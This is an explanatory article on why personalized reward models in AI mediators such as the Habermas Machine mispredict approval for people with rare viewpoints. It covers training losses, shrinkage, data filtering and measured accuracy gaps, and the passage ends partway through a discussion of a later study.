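# Errors in predicting approval for rare viewpoints in personalized reward models

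## How an AI mediator predicts what each participant will approve

A personalized reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how much a particular person would approve of a given text. It takes the text and some information about the person, such as an opinion they have written or choices they have made before, and outputs a number. Reward models are best known from chatbot training, where one model usually represents the preferences of users in general. An AI mediator uses personalized reward models to help people who disagree find a common position. It collects their views and drafts many statements that the group might accept. Asking everyone to read every draft would take too long, so the mediator predicts each person's approval and puts forward the draft with the best predicted result.

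These predictions tend to be less accurate for people whose opinions or tastes are rare in the model's training data. Since the predictions determine which draft is chosen, a mistake about someone's views can lead to a group statement that misrepresents them.

### From five opinions to one statement

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early mediator from the AI company DeepMind. One group of five UK residents considered the question "Should the government subsidize house prices?" Each had five minutes to type an answer of 10 to 200 words in private. Participant 1 thought it depended on the budget and put the health service ahead of housing. Participant 2 was in favor, provided that recipients had full employment and earned above a minimum. Participant 3 was also in favor, but wanted to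 limit the help to people who had jobs and claimed no benefits. Participant 4 was against, arguing that prices find their own level and that a subsidy would weaken the incentive to work hard and save. Participant 5 supported a subsidy as long as wages stayed so low compared with house prices.

The system put the question and all five opinions into one prompt for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned on statements earlier participants considered well written. The model produced 16 candidate statements. The system randomly reordered the opinions in the prompt for each one, which made the candidates more varied. A second copy of Chinchilla, trained differently, served as the personalized reward model. It took one candidate and one participant's opinion at a time and returned a score, for a total of 80 scores. The system then combined each candidate's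 five scores, using their mean in the main version, and showed participants the candidate with the highest result.

For the house-price group, the winning statement opened with a new sentence in favor of subsidies. The rest repeated participant 3's opinion word for word, including the remark that this should not become "a handout to the idle". It left out participant 4's objections. The statement may have won because participant 2 had asked for much the same conditions as participant 3, and participants 1 and 5 both leaned towards a subsidy. Bakker and colleagues drew this example at random from the questions that had divided a group.

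But participants 1 and 5 had written nothing about shutting out people on benefits, so their paragraphs don't show whether they would welcome that condition or resent it. The reward model still has to produce a score for each of them. It can only base that score on how earlier participants with similar-sounding opinions judged similar statements in its training data. This works well for someone who resembles many of those participants.

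### The score and the formula behind it

The reward model's input has three labelled parts: the question, a single participant's opinion and a candidate statement. The network represents this text as a vector of numbers at the final token (the last word or word fragment), and one additional linear layer converts that vector into the score. The input contains no other information about the participant, such as their age or their ratings of earlier statements, and it excludes the opinions of the other four people. Two people who submitted the same paragraph would therefore receive the same predictions, even if their other beliefs differed.

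The reward model has to be trained on comparisons because participants never report a score on the model's own scale. In the training sessions, each participant used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed with six candidate statements. Six ratings give 15 possible pairs, and after some filtering the team kept the pairs where the participant clearly agreed more with one statement than the other. The team trained the second and final version of the model on 10,434 pairs.

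The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write *r(q, o, A)* for the score of candidate *A*, given the question *q* and the opinion *o*. The probability that the writer of *o* prefers *A* to *B* is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid q, o) = \sigma\big(r(q,o,A) - r(q,o,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(q,o,A) - r(q,o,B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. A lead of one point for *A* raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

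Training looks for the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,o,\,y^+,\,y^-)\,\in\, D} \log \sigma\big(r(q,o,y^+) - r(q,o,y^-)\big)$$

Here *D* is the set of training pairs, *y⁺* is the statement the participant preferred, and *y⁻* is the other statement. Bakker and colleagues call this a standard cross-entropy loss. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the same loss for personalized reward models in general, with the user's history in place of the opinion.

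Suppose the model scores a draft against subsidies two points higher than a draft in favor for a training participant who opposes subsidies. The loss for this pair is 0.13 if the participant preferred the draft against subsidies and 2.13 if they preferred the draft in favor. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model assigned to the actual choice, so it is about seven times as large for the unexpected choice (0.88) as for the expected one (0.12). However, all participants share the parameters that this gradient updates, so the other participants' pairs affect them too.

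The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between a person's scores. Adding five points to every score for one person would leave every predicted choice unchanged. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the learned scores may therefore spread much more widely for one person than for another. This is a problem for a mediator that averages scores across people, because the average treats a point as worth the same for everyone. Bakker and colleagues say they make this assumption for simplicity.

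A score difference near zero is ambiguous. The participant may be indifferent between the two statements, or they may have strong preferences but the training data contain almost no evidence about them. The predicted probability is near 50% either way, so a system that uses only the score cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Keeping the best of sixteen

Best-of-*N* selection means generating *N* candidates and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. The table below shows the last step for the house-price group, using invented scores and three candidates instead of 16.

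| Candidate statement | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: subsidize, for people in work only | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| B: subsidize if the budget allows, and raise wages | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| C: do not subsidize | −0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | −0.80 |

Candidate A has the highest mean and wins, although a formula based only on the least satisfied person would have chosen B. Bakker and colleagues chose this procedure partly because the formula can be swapped without retraining anything. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself to write high-scoring text, but they cite work in which simple reranking did as well or better.

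The participants take no part in this step. They see the winning draft, and in the experiments they then rated it, but the mediator discards the other 15 based on predictions alone. If one of those would have suited the group better, neither the participants nor the organizers find out.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) presented the Habermas Machine, the best-known system built on this design. A generator still drafts the group statements and a personalized reward model still scores them for each member, but the system uses the scores differently. It turns each member's scores into a predicted ranking of the candidates, then holds a simulated election using the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. With the invented scores above, three of the five predicted ballots place A over B and four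 place A over C, so A would win this election as well. A ranking keeps only the order of the candidates, so differences in the spread of members' scores no longer affect the result, but the system also loses the information about how strongly participant 4 dislikes A.

The reward model in this later system is smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters, and was trained on rankings. According to *habermas machine*, a summary of the paper's supplementary materials on the forum LessWrong, participants ranked four statements at a time, and the team converted each ranking into six pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to them.

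The Habermas Machine holds a simulated vote and then a real one, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes. The system samples 16 statements, predicts how each member would rank them and keeps the winner. It does this four times, and the members then rank the four winners themselves, so 60 of the 64 drafts are eliminated before anybody reads them. The members next write critiques of the statement they chose, the machine generates and selects revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again. Unlike the bare best-of-*N* procedure, this process consults people at several points, but they choose from a shortlist of four selected using predictions. If the reward model misjudges one member in a consistent way, the mistake is likely to affect all four runs.

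### Other ways of telling the model who the person is

A reward model needs information about the person because people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another. A model that cannot distinguish between people can always favor the first answer, which leaves 49% of them permanently dissatisfied, or alternate in proportion, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A model with information about who is asking can in principle satisfy everyone. A mediator must also find one text for the whole group, and for that it needs a separate prediction for each member.

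The information can also come from sources other than a written opinion. Much of the research on personalized reward models concerns chatbots with returning users, where it usually comes from the user's past choices between pairs of responses.

The most direct method is a user embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns for each user ID during training. Zhao and colleagues place this embedding at the start of the model's input. It can capture tastes the user has never put into words, but the model has to learn it from that user's own data, so a new user does not have one.

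Poddar and colleagues avoid this limitation with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that the system infers instead of observing. In their method, variational preference learning (VPL), one network takes a handful of a person's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a vector *z*, which represents whatever about the person explains those choices. The reward model then scores a text given *z*, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies as before. Training rewards the two networks for predicting the person's choices and penalizes them when the distribution of *z* strays far from a common starting distribution. A recent successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), derives a bell-shaped distribution from each past choice and multiplies these together. Each additional choice narrows the product, so its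 width reflects how much evidence there is about the user.

Barreto and colleagues describe a person by a set of weights. Their model first learns, from many raters, general features that make a text more or less attractive. For a new person, it keeps these features fixed and learns only how much weight the person gives each one, so a few examples are enough. The method assumes that the features learned from earlier raters include the ones the new person cares about.

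A mediator can also include some of the person's earlier choices in the prompt and let the language model infer the pattern. Zhao and colleagues combine this with an embedding.

Finally, instead of using a special reward model, a mediator can give a general-purpose language model a profile of the person and ask it how that person would judge the candidate statements. Chooi and colleagues used ChatGPT this way to create preferences for imaginary voters. Tessler and colleagues tested a version of the idea on real people. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, at the time a much larger and more modern model than their own, the question and a participant's opinion, and had it rank the candidate statements. According to the LessWrong summary, its rankings were better than chance but clearly worse than those of the small fine-tuned reward model. This suggests that training specifically on people's real preferences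 helped more than size did, but language models have improved a great deal since 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro came out, so the result may not hold for current ones.

A mediator's choice between these methods depends largely on what information can be collected from strangers in a few minutes. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants, with no record of past choices, for every session. A paragraph of opinion is quick to collect and addresses the question under discussion, but it is short (an average of 65 words in the Habermas Machine experiments) and depends on how well people express themselves. This difference in inputs also affects how well evidence from one setting applies to the other. Zhao and colleagues measured errors for rare preferences in three personalized methods, including VPL, but all three scored responses to users' queries rather than drafts of a group statement.

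### Outnumbered in the group, or rare in the data

In this literature, "minority" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can describe a person who is outnumbered in the current discussion or a person whose view has few examples in the training data. A person can be in either kind of minority without being in the other.

In another of Bakker and colleagues' groups, four people considered whether smoking should be banned in the home. Three said no, because a ban would be impossible to police or because the state has no business in private homes. Participant 3 said yes, because smoking damages health and burdens the health service. The selected statement supported a ban in public places but rejected one in the home, and participant 3 somewhat disagreed with it. The reward model probably had plenty of data for predicting this reaction, since the training questions covered smoking and the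 health argument for a ban is very familiar. A statement can have the highest mean predicted score even when one of the four scores is low, so participant 3 may well have been outvoted despite an accurate prediction.

In another group of five people asked the same question, three might burn tobacco at home as part of a religious rite. They too oppose the ban, and in this group they are the majority. Opinions like theirs are presumably very rare among British participants on a crowdsourcing site. The training data do include many people who oppose the ban because they value privacy, and most of those would be content with a statement that calls smoking a harmful habit and adds that people may do as they like at home. The reward model is likely to predict that the three will be content with it too, because they gave the same answer. But their reason is different, and they would more probably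 object to a text that describes their rite as a bad habit.

Tessler and colleagues use "minority" for people who are outnumbered. They divided each group by whether its members agreed or disagreed with a one-sentence position on the question, and called the smaller side the minority. Zhao and colleagues use the word for people with a low support rate, which measures how far other people in the training data share their preferences. Evidence that a mediator gives due weight to outnumbered participants therefore does not conflict with evidence that reward models do badly on rare preferences. Below, a "minority in the group" is someone outnumbered in the discussion, and a "rare viewpoint" is one with few examples in the training data.

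The reward model makes these errors because a person's viewpoint is rare, not because the person is outnumbered in the group. The errors do the most harm when the person is also outnumbered, even though a group with three tobacco-burning members gets three wrong predictions and a group with one gets only one. Three dissatisfied people out of five will give the statement low ratings, and in a system with a real vote they can defeat it if the shortlist contains anything better. A single dissatisfied member can't defeat the statement or pull the group's average rating down much when the other four approve, so the prediction looks successful from the outside. That member can write a critique, but the revised drafts go through the same reward model, which still has very little evidence about people like them.

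## Why the model fits rare opinions poorly

Errors in a predicted score can be random noise, too high for one draft and too low for the next, or a consistent bias towards what most people would think. Noise in one member's predicted scores makes the mediator's choice more random. Bias favors the same kind of draft every time, and generating more candidates does not average it out. Most of the causes below produce bias, though some also add noise.

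### Every pair counts the same

The training loss is an average over all training pairs. If 5% of users share a preference type and every user contributes the same number of pairs, that group's choices make up 5% of the pairs in that average. In Bakker and colleagues' final training set, this would be about 520 of the 10,434 pairs, scattered over many unrelated questions.

Suppose these 5% prefer draft A to draft B, the other 95% prefer B, and the model cannot yet distinguish the two groups. Every pair then affects the same score difference. At the start of training, when the predicted probability is 50%, each pair has the same influence, so the larger number of pairs favouring B moves the score towards B. As the score moves, the majority's choices become less surprising and each of their pairs has less influence, while each minority pair has more. The two sides balance when the model gives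 A a probability of 5%, because the majority's total influence (0.95 × 0.05) then equals the minority's (0.05 × 0.95). This probability matches the population's overall preferences, but it is badly wrong for every member of the 5%, who all prefer A.

A personalized model can avoid this by giving the two types different scores, but learning the distinction lowers the loss very little. Telling the types apart perfectly would reduce the average loss on such pairs by 0.20, or by 0.06 if the rarer type made up 1% of users. In an evenly divided population, the reduction would be 0.69. Bakker and colleagues trained their reward model for less than one pass through the data and stopped when the loss on a validation set no longer fell. That loss is also an average over everyone, so it can level off while predictions for rare types are still poor.

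Zhao and colleagues explain the accuracy gaps they found in much the same way, adding that common preferences produce gradients that are more consistent as well as more frequent. Giving extra weight to pairs from users with rare preferences raises accuracy for those users, as we would expect if this explanation is right. On this explanation, the model's errors consistently lean towards the majority's preferences.

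### Shrinkage towards the average

When there is little evidence about a person, a sensible prediction stays close to the population average. This pull is called shrinkage, and statisticians often build it in on purpose. In its simplest form, the estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar{u} + \frac{k}{n+k}\,\mu$$

Here *n* is the number of observations of the person, *ū* is the estimate from those observations alone, and *μ* is the population mean. The constant *k* sets how strongly the formula pulls the estimate toward *μ*. The result is the value that minimizes the error in fitting the person's observations plus a penalty of *k* times the squared distance from *μ*.

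Suppose a person's choices suggest that they would score draft A two points above draft B, while the average person scores A one point below B. The estimates below use *k* = 20.

| Observations (*n*) | Weight on own evidence | Estimated lead of A | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 82% |

After five observations the model still predicts the wrong choice, and after 100 it predicts the right one with slightly too little confidence. The error is always towards *μ*, so it consistently biases predictions for anyone far from the average.

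Shrinkage is popular because it helps most people. Suppose that people's true values follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and that single observations of one person have a variance of 20, which makes *k* = 20 the best choice. Averaging five observations without shrinkage gives an expected squared error of 4 for everyone. With shrinkage, the error falls to 0.8 for someone one standard deviation from the population mean but rises to 5.9 for someone three standard deviations away. Shrinkage increases the error for anyone more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, which is roughly the one person in 70 with the most unusual views.

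Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model in which each user's weights are the sum of a population term and a personal deviation, with a training loss that penalizes large deviations. They fitted it to Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses, and then tried to adapt it to 60 new users. With five pairs per user, the personal deviation fitted noise and made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the population term alone. With more pairs, the personal deviation no longer reduced accuracy, but it didn't improve it either.

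The penalty that holds the personal terms back does not seem to be the cause, since removing it made no difference. Restricting the test to users with at least 250 pairs made no difference either. These data may contain little individual taste. But accuracy averaged over all users can also hide improvements for rare viewpoints. If 1% of users each gained 20 points, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

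In Bakker and colleagues' mediator, a new participant has no past choices. For a reward model that takes written opinions as input, *n* is closer to the number of training participants who wrote something similar. The network has no explicit *k*, though stopping training early is known to act much like a penalty in simple models. When few people wrote anything similar, the prediction relies on people whose opinions are only loosely related.

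### Features learned from everyone else

Many personalized reward models describe each person with a short list of numbers, either an embedding or a set of weights on shared features. The list is too short to record every way people differ, so training fills it with the differences that explain the most choices, which are differences among large numbers of people.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyzes a recommender system that stores everyone's ratings in a table and keeps only a low-rank approximation of it. Suppose 90 users all like the same ten popular items and ten other users like ten niche items instead, and the table has a 1 where a user likes an item and a 0 elsewhere. The strength of each group's pattern is its singular value, which is √(90 × 10) = 30 for the majority and √(10 × 10) = 10 for the minority. If the approximation has room for only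 one pattern, it keeps the stronger one. It then reproduces the majority's ratings exactly and gives the other ten users a zero for every item, including the ones they like. In the paper's model, the system then recommends popular items to them.

If those ten users also mildly liked some popular items, the simplification would keep that part of their taste. The model would then represent unusual users by what they share with everyone else, so this cause also shifts predictions consistently toward common tastes.

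Fedorova and colleagues found a similar pattern in a fine-tuned language model, which has no such table. They trained a small model on reading histories from the book site Goodreads, and it mostly recommended popular books to readers with niche tastes. They then added niche titles to the histories of 80% of the mainstream readers in the training data. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, although their own histories had not changed. This suggests that the original model rarely recommended niche books because too few people in the data had read them.

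Barreto and colleagues tested whether features learned from people in general can be adapted to an individual. They took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, and refitted its last layer to ten choices from each new user. This did no better than the original model. Their own model, which had learned its features from data that distinguished between raters, predicted about 70% of users' choices correctly with the same ten examples. The users were simulated, and each one liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length.

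Eldagla and colleagues may have found no gain for a similar reason, since they worked with the frozen internal features of a general reward model. Their method did recover individual preferences planted in the data, but they defined those preferences in terms of the same features, so the check could not detect tastes that the features fail to represent. In contrast, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports almost equal accuracy for large and small groups of users on PRISM, another set of choices between chatbot responses. However, it formed the groups by clustering, which can place a very unusual person in a large group.

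### What a short paragraph leaves open

More data about rare viewpoints would weaken the causes described so far, but it would not fix errors that arise because the input is short. In the house-price group, participant 5 had not mentioned people on benefits, so the model had to guess how they would react to a statement that excluded those people. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people who write a paragraph like participant 5's would accept the exclusion. A perfectly trained model would then predict with 95% confidence that participant 5 will accept it too. The few who would resent it may have lived on benefits themselves. Training on a million more people would not correct the prediction for them, because nothing in their paragraphs distinguishes them from the majority.

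This error also shifts predictions in a consistent direction, but not always toward the population average. For people who burn tobacco as part of a rite, the predictions lean toward the reactions of a typical opponent of a smoking ban, even if most of the population supports the ban.

### Dialect and second-language writing

The way people write can also make their views harder to predict. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 general reward models on 1,843 examples in which one of two responses was known to be better. They used rules to convert the prompts and responses into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. Accuracy was lower on the converted text than on the originals for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

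That result concerns accuracy, and the evidence is mixed on whether the models also penalize the dialect itself. All 17 models gave lower scores to responses converted into African American Language than to the originals. But when Mire and colleagues compared texts that people had written in African American Language with human translations into mainstream English, 11 of the 17 tended to score the African American Language version higher. Part of the penalty in the first comparison may therefore come from the somewhat unnatural wording that the conversion rules produce.

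*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found that reward models' preferences change with context. The models scored isolated words found only in the dialect higher than words found only in standard English, but they penalized the dialect in full passages of reasoning, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. Yang's comparison of gradients, which show how training on a text would change a language model's parameters, may help explain why accuracy suffers. Two versions of the same problem, one in standard English and one in dialect, produced gradients less alike than those of two unrelated texts in standard English. If the same holds for opinions, much of what a reward model learns from people who write standard English will not carry over to someone who makes the same point in dialect. The model would then fit that person poorly, as it does people with rare viewpoints, even if the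 person's view is common.

Neither paper tested a mediator, where a participant may write in dialect but the drafts are usually in standard English. The changes in the direction of the effect suggest that dialect adds noise more than a uniform penalty. This noise can pull predictions towards the average, because a model that gets less information from the opinion has to rely more on what people generally prefer.

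Writing in a second language probably causes a similar problem. A person with a limited vocabulary may leave out the qualification that made their view unusual, so what remains looks like the common position. Time pressure makes this worse. In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, the system drafted the statements without the opinion of any participant who had not finished within five minutes.

### Which opinions reach the training data

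A viewpoint can also become rarer during data collection. Bakker and colleagues started with 3,500 questions written by a language model and kept 2,922 after checking them by hand. The questions they removed included some that seemed likely to provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes, especially where a discussion might affect groups defined by religion, race or disability. This protected the participants, but it also removed subjects on which unusual religious and cultural views would have come up.

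All the participants were UK residents recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the sample less diverse and that the statements may unduly reflect the participants' views.

Participants rated every statement twice, and the next filter kept only the 1,028 of 1,524 whose two sets of ratings agreed closely enough. Losing a third of the raters matters most for rare views. If one person in 1,000 holds a view, there is a 22% chance that nobody among 1,524 people does. Even if the filter removes people at random, that chance rises to 36% among the remaining 1,028.

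The filter may not remove raters at random. It uses Cohen's kappa, which compares a rater's consistency with what chance would produce given the ratings that person tends to use. Two people who both change their rating by one point half the time can therefore get very different scores. If one of them spreads ratings evenly over the seven-point scale, their kappa is about 0.78, well above the threshold of 0.6. If the other dislikes every statement and answers only 2 or 3, their kappa is 0, and the filter removes them. A person whose views never appear in the drafts could easily answer like that. But the filter also removes people who click at random, which makes the remaining evidence about every viewpoint clearer.

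The team then discarded all pairs of statements that a participant had rated within one point of each other. Someone who found all six drafts about equally poor therefore contributed nothing to the reward model. Bakker and colleagues report that this stricter rule made training faster and improved results on held-out pairs, but the improvement is an average over all raters.

The reward model also influenced the data. In the second round of collection, its first version picked which drafts people would rate, two from every batch of 16. If it misjudged a rare viewpoint, it probably passed over drafts that would have suited people who held it, so the data lacked the ratings that could have corrected the mistake. The system varied its formula for combining scores, sometimes giving more weight to the least satisfied person, but this helps only if the model correctly predicts who that is. Participants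 also rated some drafts written without their own opinion, which at least gave the model examples of how people react when a draft ignores their views.

Any of these steps could have reduced the number of unusual views in the data, but Bakker and colleagues did not measure whether they did. If so, the errors would be partly random, because predictions for a viewpoint with few examples depend heavily on which people provided them. The errors would also be systematically biased wherever the people removed differed from those who stayed.

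The 10,434 pairs that remained come to about ten for each retained rater. Barreto and colleagues' theory suggests that more raters would help more than additional pairs from the same ones. They derive a limit on how far the loss in the training data can differ from the loss in the whole population. It depends on the quantity

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid h)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid h]\big)\right)$$

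where *m* is the number of raters, *n* is the number of pairs from each, and *ℓ* is the loss on a pair from rater *h*. The first term in the brackets is the variation within each rater's own pairs, and collecting more pairs per rater shrinks it. The second is the variation between raters, and only recruiting more of them reduces its effect. For a fixed budget, the limit is lowest with one pair from each of as many raters as possible. Even then it applies to the average user, so a large sample could satisfy it while still having almost nobody with a particular rare view.

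### Why reading the opinion is not enough

One objection is that a personalized reward model reads the participant's own opinion, so it should not need to guess from the majority's views, even when the participant's view is rare.

Conditioning on the person's opinion solves part of the problem, even for rare views, when the drafts differ on exactly the point the person has addressed. If a participant writes that all speed limits should be abolished, a language model can predict from the meaning of the words, without examples of such people, that the participant will prefer a draft abolishing limits to one lowering them.

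But a mediator's drafts are mostly compromises, and they seldom differ so plainly. Suppose the participant wants speed limits removed because they believe drivers take more care without signs to rely on. One draft keeps the limits but relaxes enforcement, and another keeps them but redesigns streets so that drivers slow down on their own. Most people in the training data who dislike speed limits probably want to drive faster and would choose relaxed enforcement, but this participant cares about safety and might well choose the redesigned streets. To predict that choice, the model must have learned how people with this reason react to compromises, or be able to infer it from its general knowledge.

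Including the opinion *o* in the score *r(q, o, A)* allows the score to vary with the opinion, but it does not determine what the score should be for opinions unlike those in the training data. For these, the network has to extrapolate from other opinions, and the causes described above influence how it does so.

Bakker and colleagues compared their reward model with simple rules, including several that choose whichever draft shares the most wording with the participant's opinion. The reward model was more accurate than all of them, so its advantage must come from something beyond matching words, likely the ratings of earlier participants. Those ratings contain the least information about people with rare views. Zhao and colleagues found that three methods with information about the user were still less accurate for users with rare preferences.

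Barreto and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the model had evidence about the person but no training on people like them. They gave two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten choices by a simulated user and asked them to predict another. Neither did better than chance. The simulated tastes were odder than most real opinions, since some users cared about things like the number of adverbs, and both models date from 2024. A current model may well have learned more about why somebody would want to abolish speed limits to improve safety, but it would still need to infer that reason from a short paragraph whose author may not have stated it.

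## How much worse the predictions are, as measured

Published gaps in accuracy between predicting common and rare preferences range from almost zero to 55 percentage points. Much of that variation arises because researchers measured different things in different groups of people.

### Accuracy one person at a time

The usual test uses pairs of texts held out from training. A user has already chosen one text from each pair, and the model gets the pair right if it gives that text the higher score. The model's accuracy for a user is the share of that user's pairs it gets right. Random guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy far below that means the model tends to predict the reverse of what the user wants. A mediator that relied on such predictions would steer away from the drafts the user likes.

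An average over all users can hide this. If a model is right 88% of the time for 85% of users and 57% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 83%. Some researchers therefore report minority accuracy and majority accuracy separately, which requires a rule for who belongs to the minority. Zhao and colleagues use the support rate. For a simulated user *u*, they calculate it as

$$\mathrm{Supp}(u) = \frac{1}{N_u\,(|U|-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\;\sum_{v \neq u} \mathbb{1}\big[\,v \text{ agrees with } u \text{ on pair } i\,\big]$$

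where *N_u* is the number of pairs user *u* has judged, *U* is the set of all users, and the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. A support rate of 0.9 means that other users would make the same choice as *u* nine times out of ten. In one of their two datasets, the 15% of users with the lowest rates form the minority.

The 15% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Fitting a straight line to accuracy against support rate for all users avoids it. The slope of this line would be zero if rarity made no difference. A slope of 0.77 means that when a user's support rate is 10 percentage points lower, accuracy is 7.7 points lower on average.

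Zhao and colleagues also report two general measures of inequality. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the users' accuracies divided by their mean. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two users' accuracies, divided by twice the mean. Both rise when some users get much worse predictions than others, but neither shows whether those users have rare preferences. Chance also raises both measures. With 20 test pairs per user, chance alone would give the accuracies a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, even if the model were equally accurate for every user.

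Few studies report calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match what people do. When a well-calibrated model gives choices a probability of 80%, people make those choices 80% of the time. A wrong prediction lowers accuracy by the same amount whether the model was 51% or 99% confident. That difference in confidence matters to a mediator that averages scores, because one large wrong score can outweigh several small correct ones.

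Calibration also needs checking separately for people with rare preferences. In the earlier example of drafts A and B, the model's predictions were perfectly calibrated for the whole population but not for the people who preferred A.

### Simulated users with rare tastes

Zhao and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on rarity in two datasets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, each prompt comes with eight chatbot responses, and ten existing reward models have scored each response. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model. The user chooses the response with the highest weighted score and rejects the one with the lowest.

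Zhao and colleagues created 100 such users, with 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs each. They drew the weights from a distribution that puts nearly all of a typical user's weight on a single reward model. The 100 users therefore have only about ten distinct tastes, and the 15 in the minority probably share one or two.

In DSP, 500 simulated users each prefer one style of answer. Of these users, 60% prefer the academic style, 25% the business style, 5% the literary style, 5% the entertaining style, and 5% plain answers written without an assigned role. The three 5% groups are the minority. A user's support rate here is the size of their own group. In each pair, the user picks the answer in their preferred style over one drawn at random from the other four styles.

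The table shows accuracy in percent, with the slope of accuracy on support rate for each dataset.

| Model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | Slope | DSP minority | DSP majority | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 56.7 | 87.9 | 0.77 | 31.5 | 78.8 | 0.68 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 0.74 | 30.9 | 77.2 | 0.66 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 0.80 | 33.7 | 78.2 | 0.64 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 0.52 | 69.7 | 78.4 | 0.24 |

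The model without personalization is an ordinary reward model that gets no information about the user. It did little better than chance for the Personal-LLM minority and was wrong on more than two thirds of the pairs for the DSP minority.

A simple calculation comes close to the DSP figure of 31.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured. Suppose a model ranks the academic style first, the business style second and the three rare styles below them for every user. For someone who prefers literary answers, half of the alternatives are academic or business answers, and the model gets all of those pairs wrong. The other half are in the two remaining rare styles, and the model gets about half of those pairs right on average. Its overall accuracy is therefore 25%.

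The other three models receive information about the user. VPL infers a hidden description of the user from past choices. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) passes a few of the user's choices through an additional network trained to predict further choices from examples. Personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback (P-RLHF) learns an embedding for each user ID.

On DSP, VPL and GPO performed almost the same as the ordinary reward model, for both common and rare tastes. They seem to have learned the population's ranking of the styles and made hardly any use of information about the individual. On Personal-LLM, both did worse for the minority than a model with no personalization. VPL got 19 fewer of the minority's 300 test pairs right, which could be chance, especially if those pairs represent only one or two tastes. GPO got 68 fewer right. Its accuracy for the minority was 34%,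 meaning it predicted the opposite of these users' preferences about two thirds of the time, although it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model for the majority.

P-RLHF raised minority accuracy to about 70% on both datasets. One plausible reason is that it gives each user their own parameters, whereas VPL and GPO interpret a user's choices with a shared network trained mostly on common preferences. On Personal-LLM, however, P-RLHF was still wrong on 30% of the minority's pairs, compared with 11% of the majority's. Based on that dataset's Gini coefficients, the accuracy for two randomly chosen users differed by an average of 17 points under the ordinary model, 23 under GPO and 13 under P-RLHF.

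These users were not inherently hard to predict. They were simulated, so they never contradicted themselves. When Zhao and colleagues continued training P-RLHF on the minority's pairs alone, minority accuracy rose to 87% on Personal-LLM and 83% on DSP. Training on everyone's pairs together had not made full use of the evidence about rare tastes in the data.

Zhao and colleagues give an example of how confident such an error can be. A simulated user who liked literary answers asked for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt, and preferred a rhyming reply. P-RLHF scored the rhyme 3.8 points below a plain numbered list, giving the user's actual choice a probability of 2%. They picked this case to illustrate the benefit of their own training method, so it doesn't show how common confident errors are.

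The gaps could be larger or smaller in a mediator. The DSP minorities dislike the majority's style on every prompt, whereas a real participant with an unusual reason for opposing speed limits may share most of their neighbors' other opinions. A real participant also states their view in words, which these simulated users never do. However, a group that makes up 5% or 15% of the population is much more common than a view that one person in 1,000 holds. The Personal-LLM test pairs are also easy, because they compare the user's favorite of eight responses with their least favorite, while a mediator has to rank drafts that often differ only in a sentence or two.

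### Forty thousand choices from one user

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, since, according to one of its headings, personalization protects minority viewpoints. The paper compares eight methods on three datasets. It counts someone as a minority user if their choices match the majority vote of all users on fewer than 50% of pairs.

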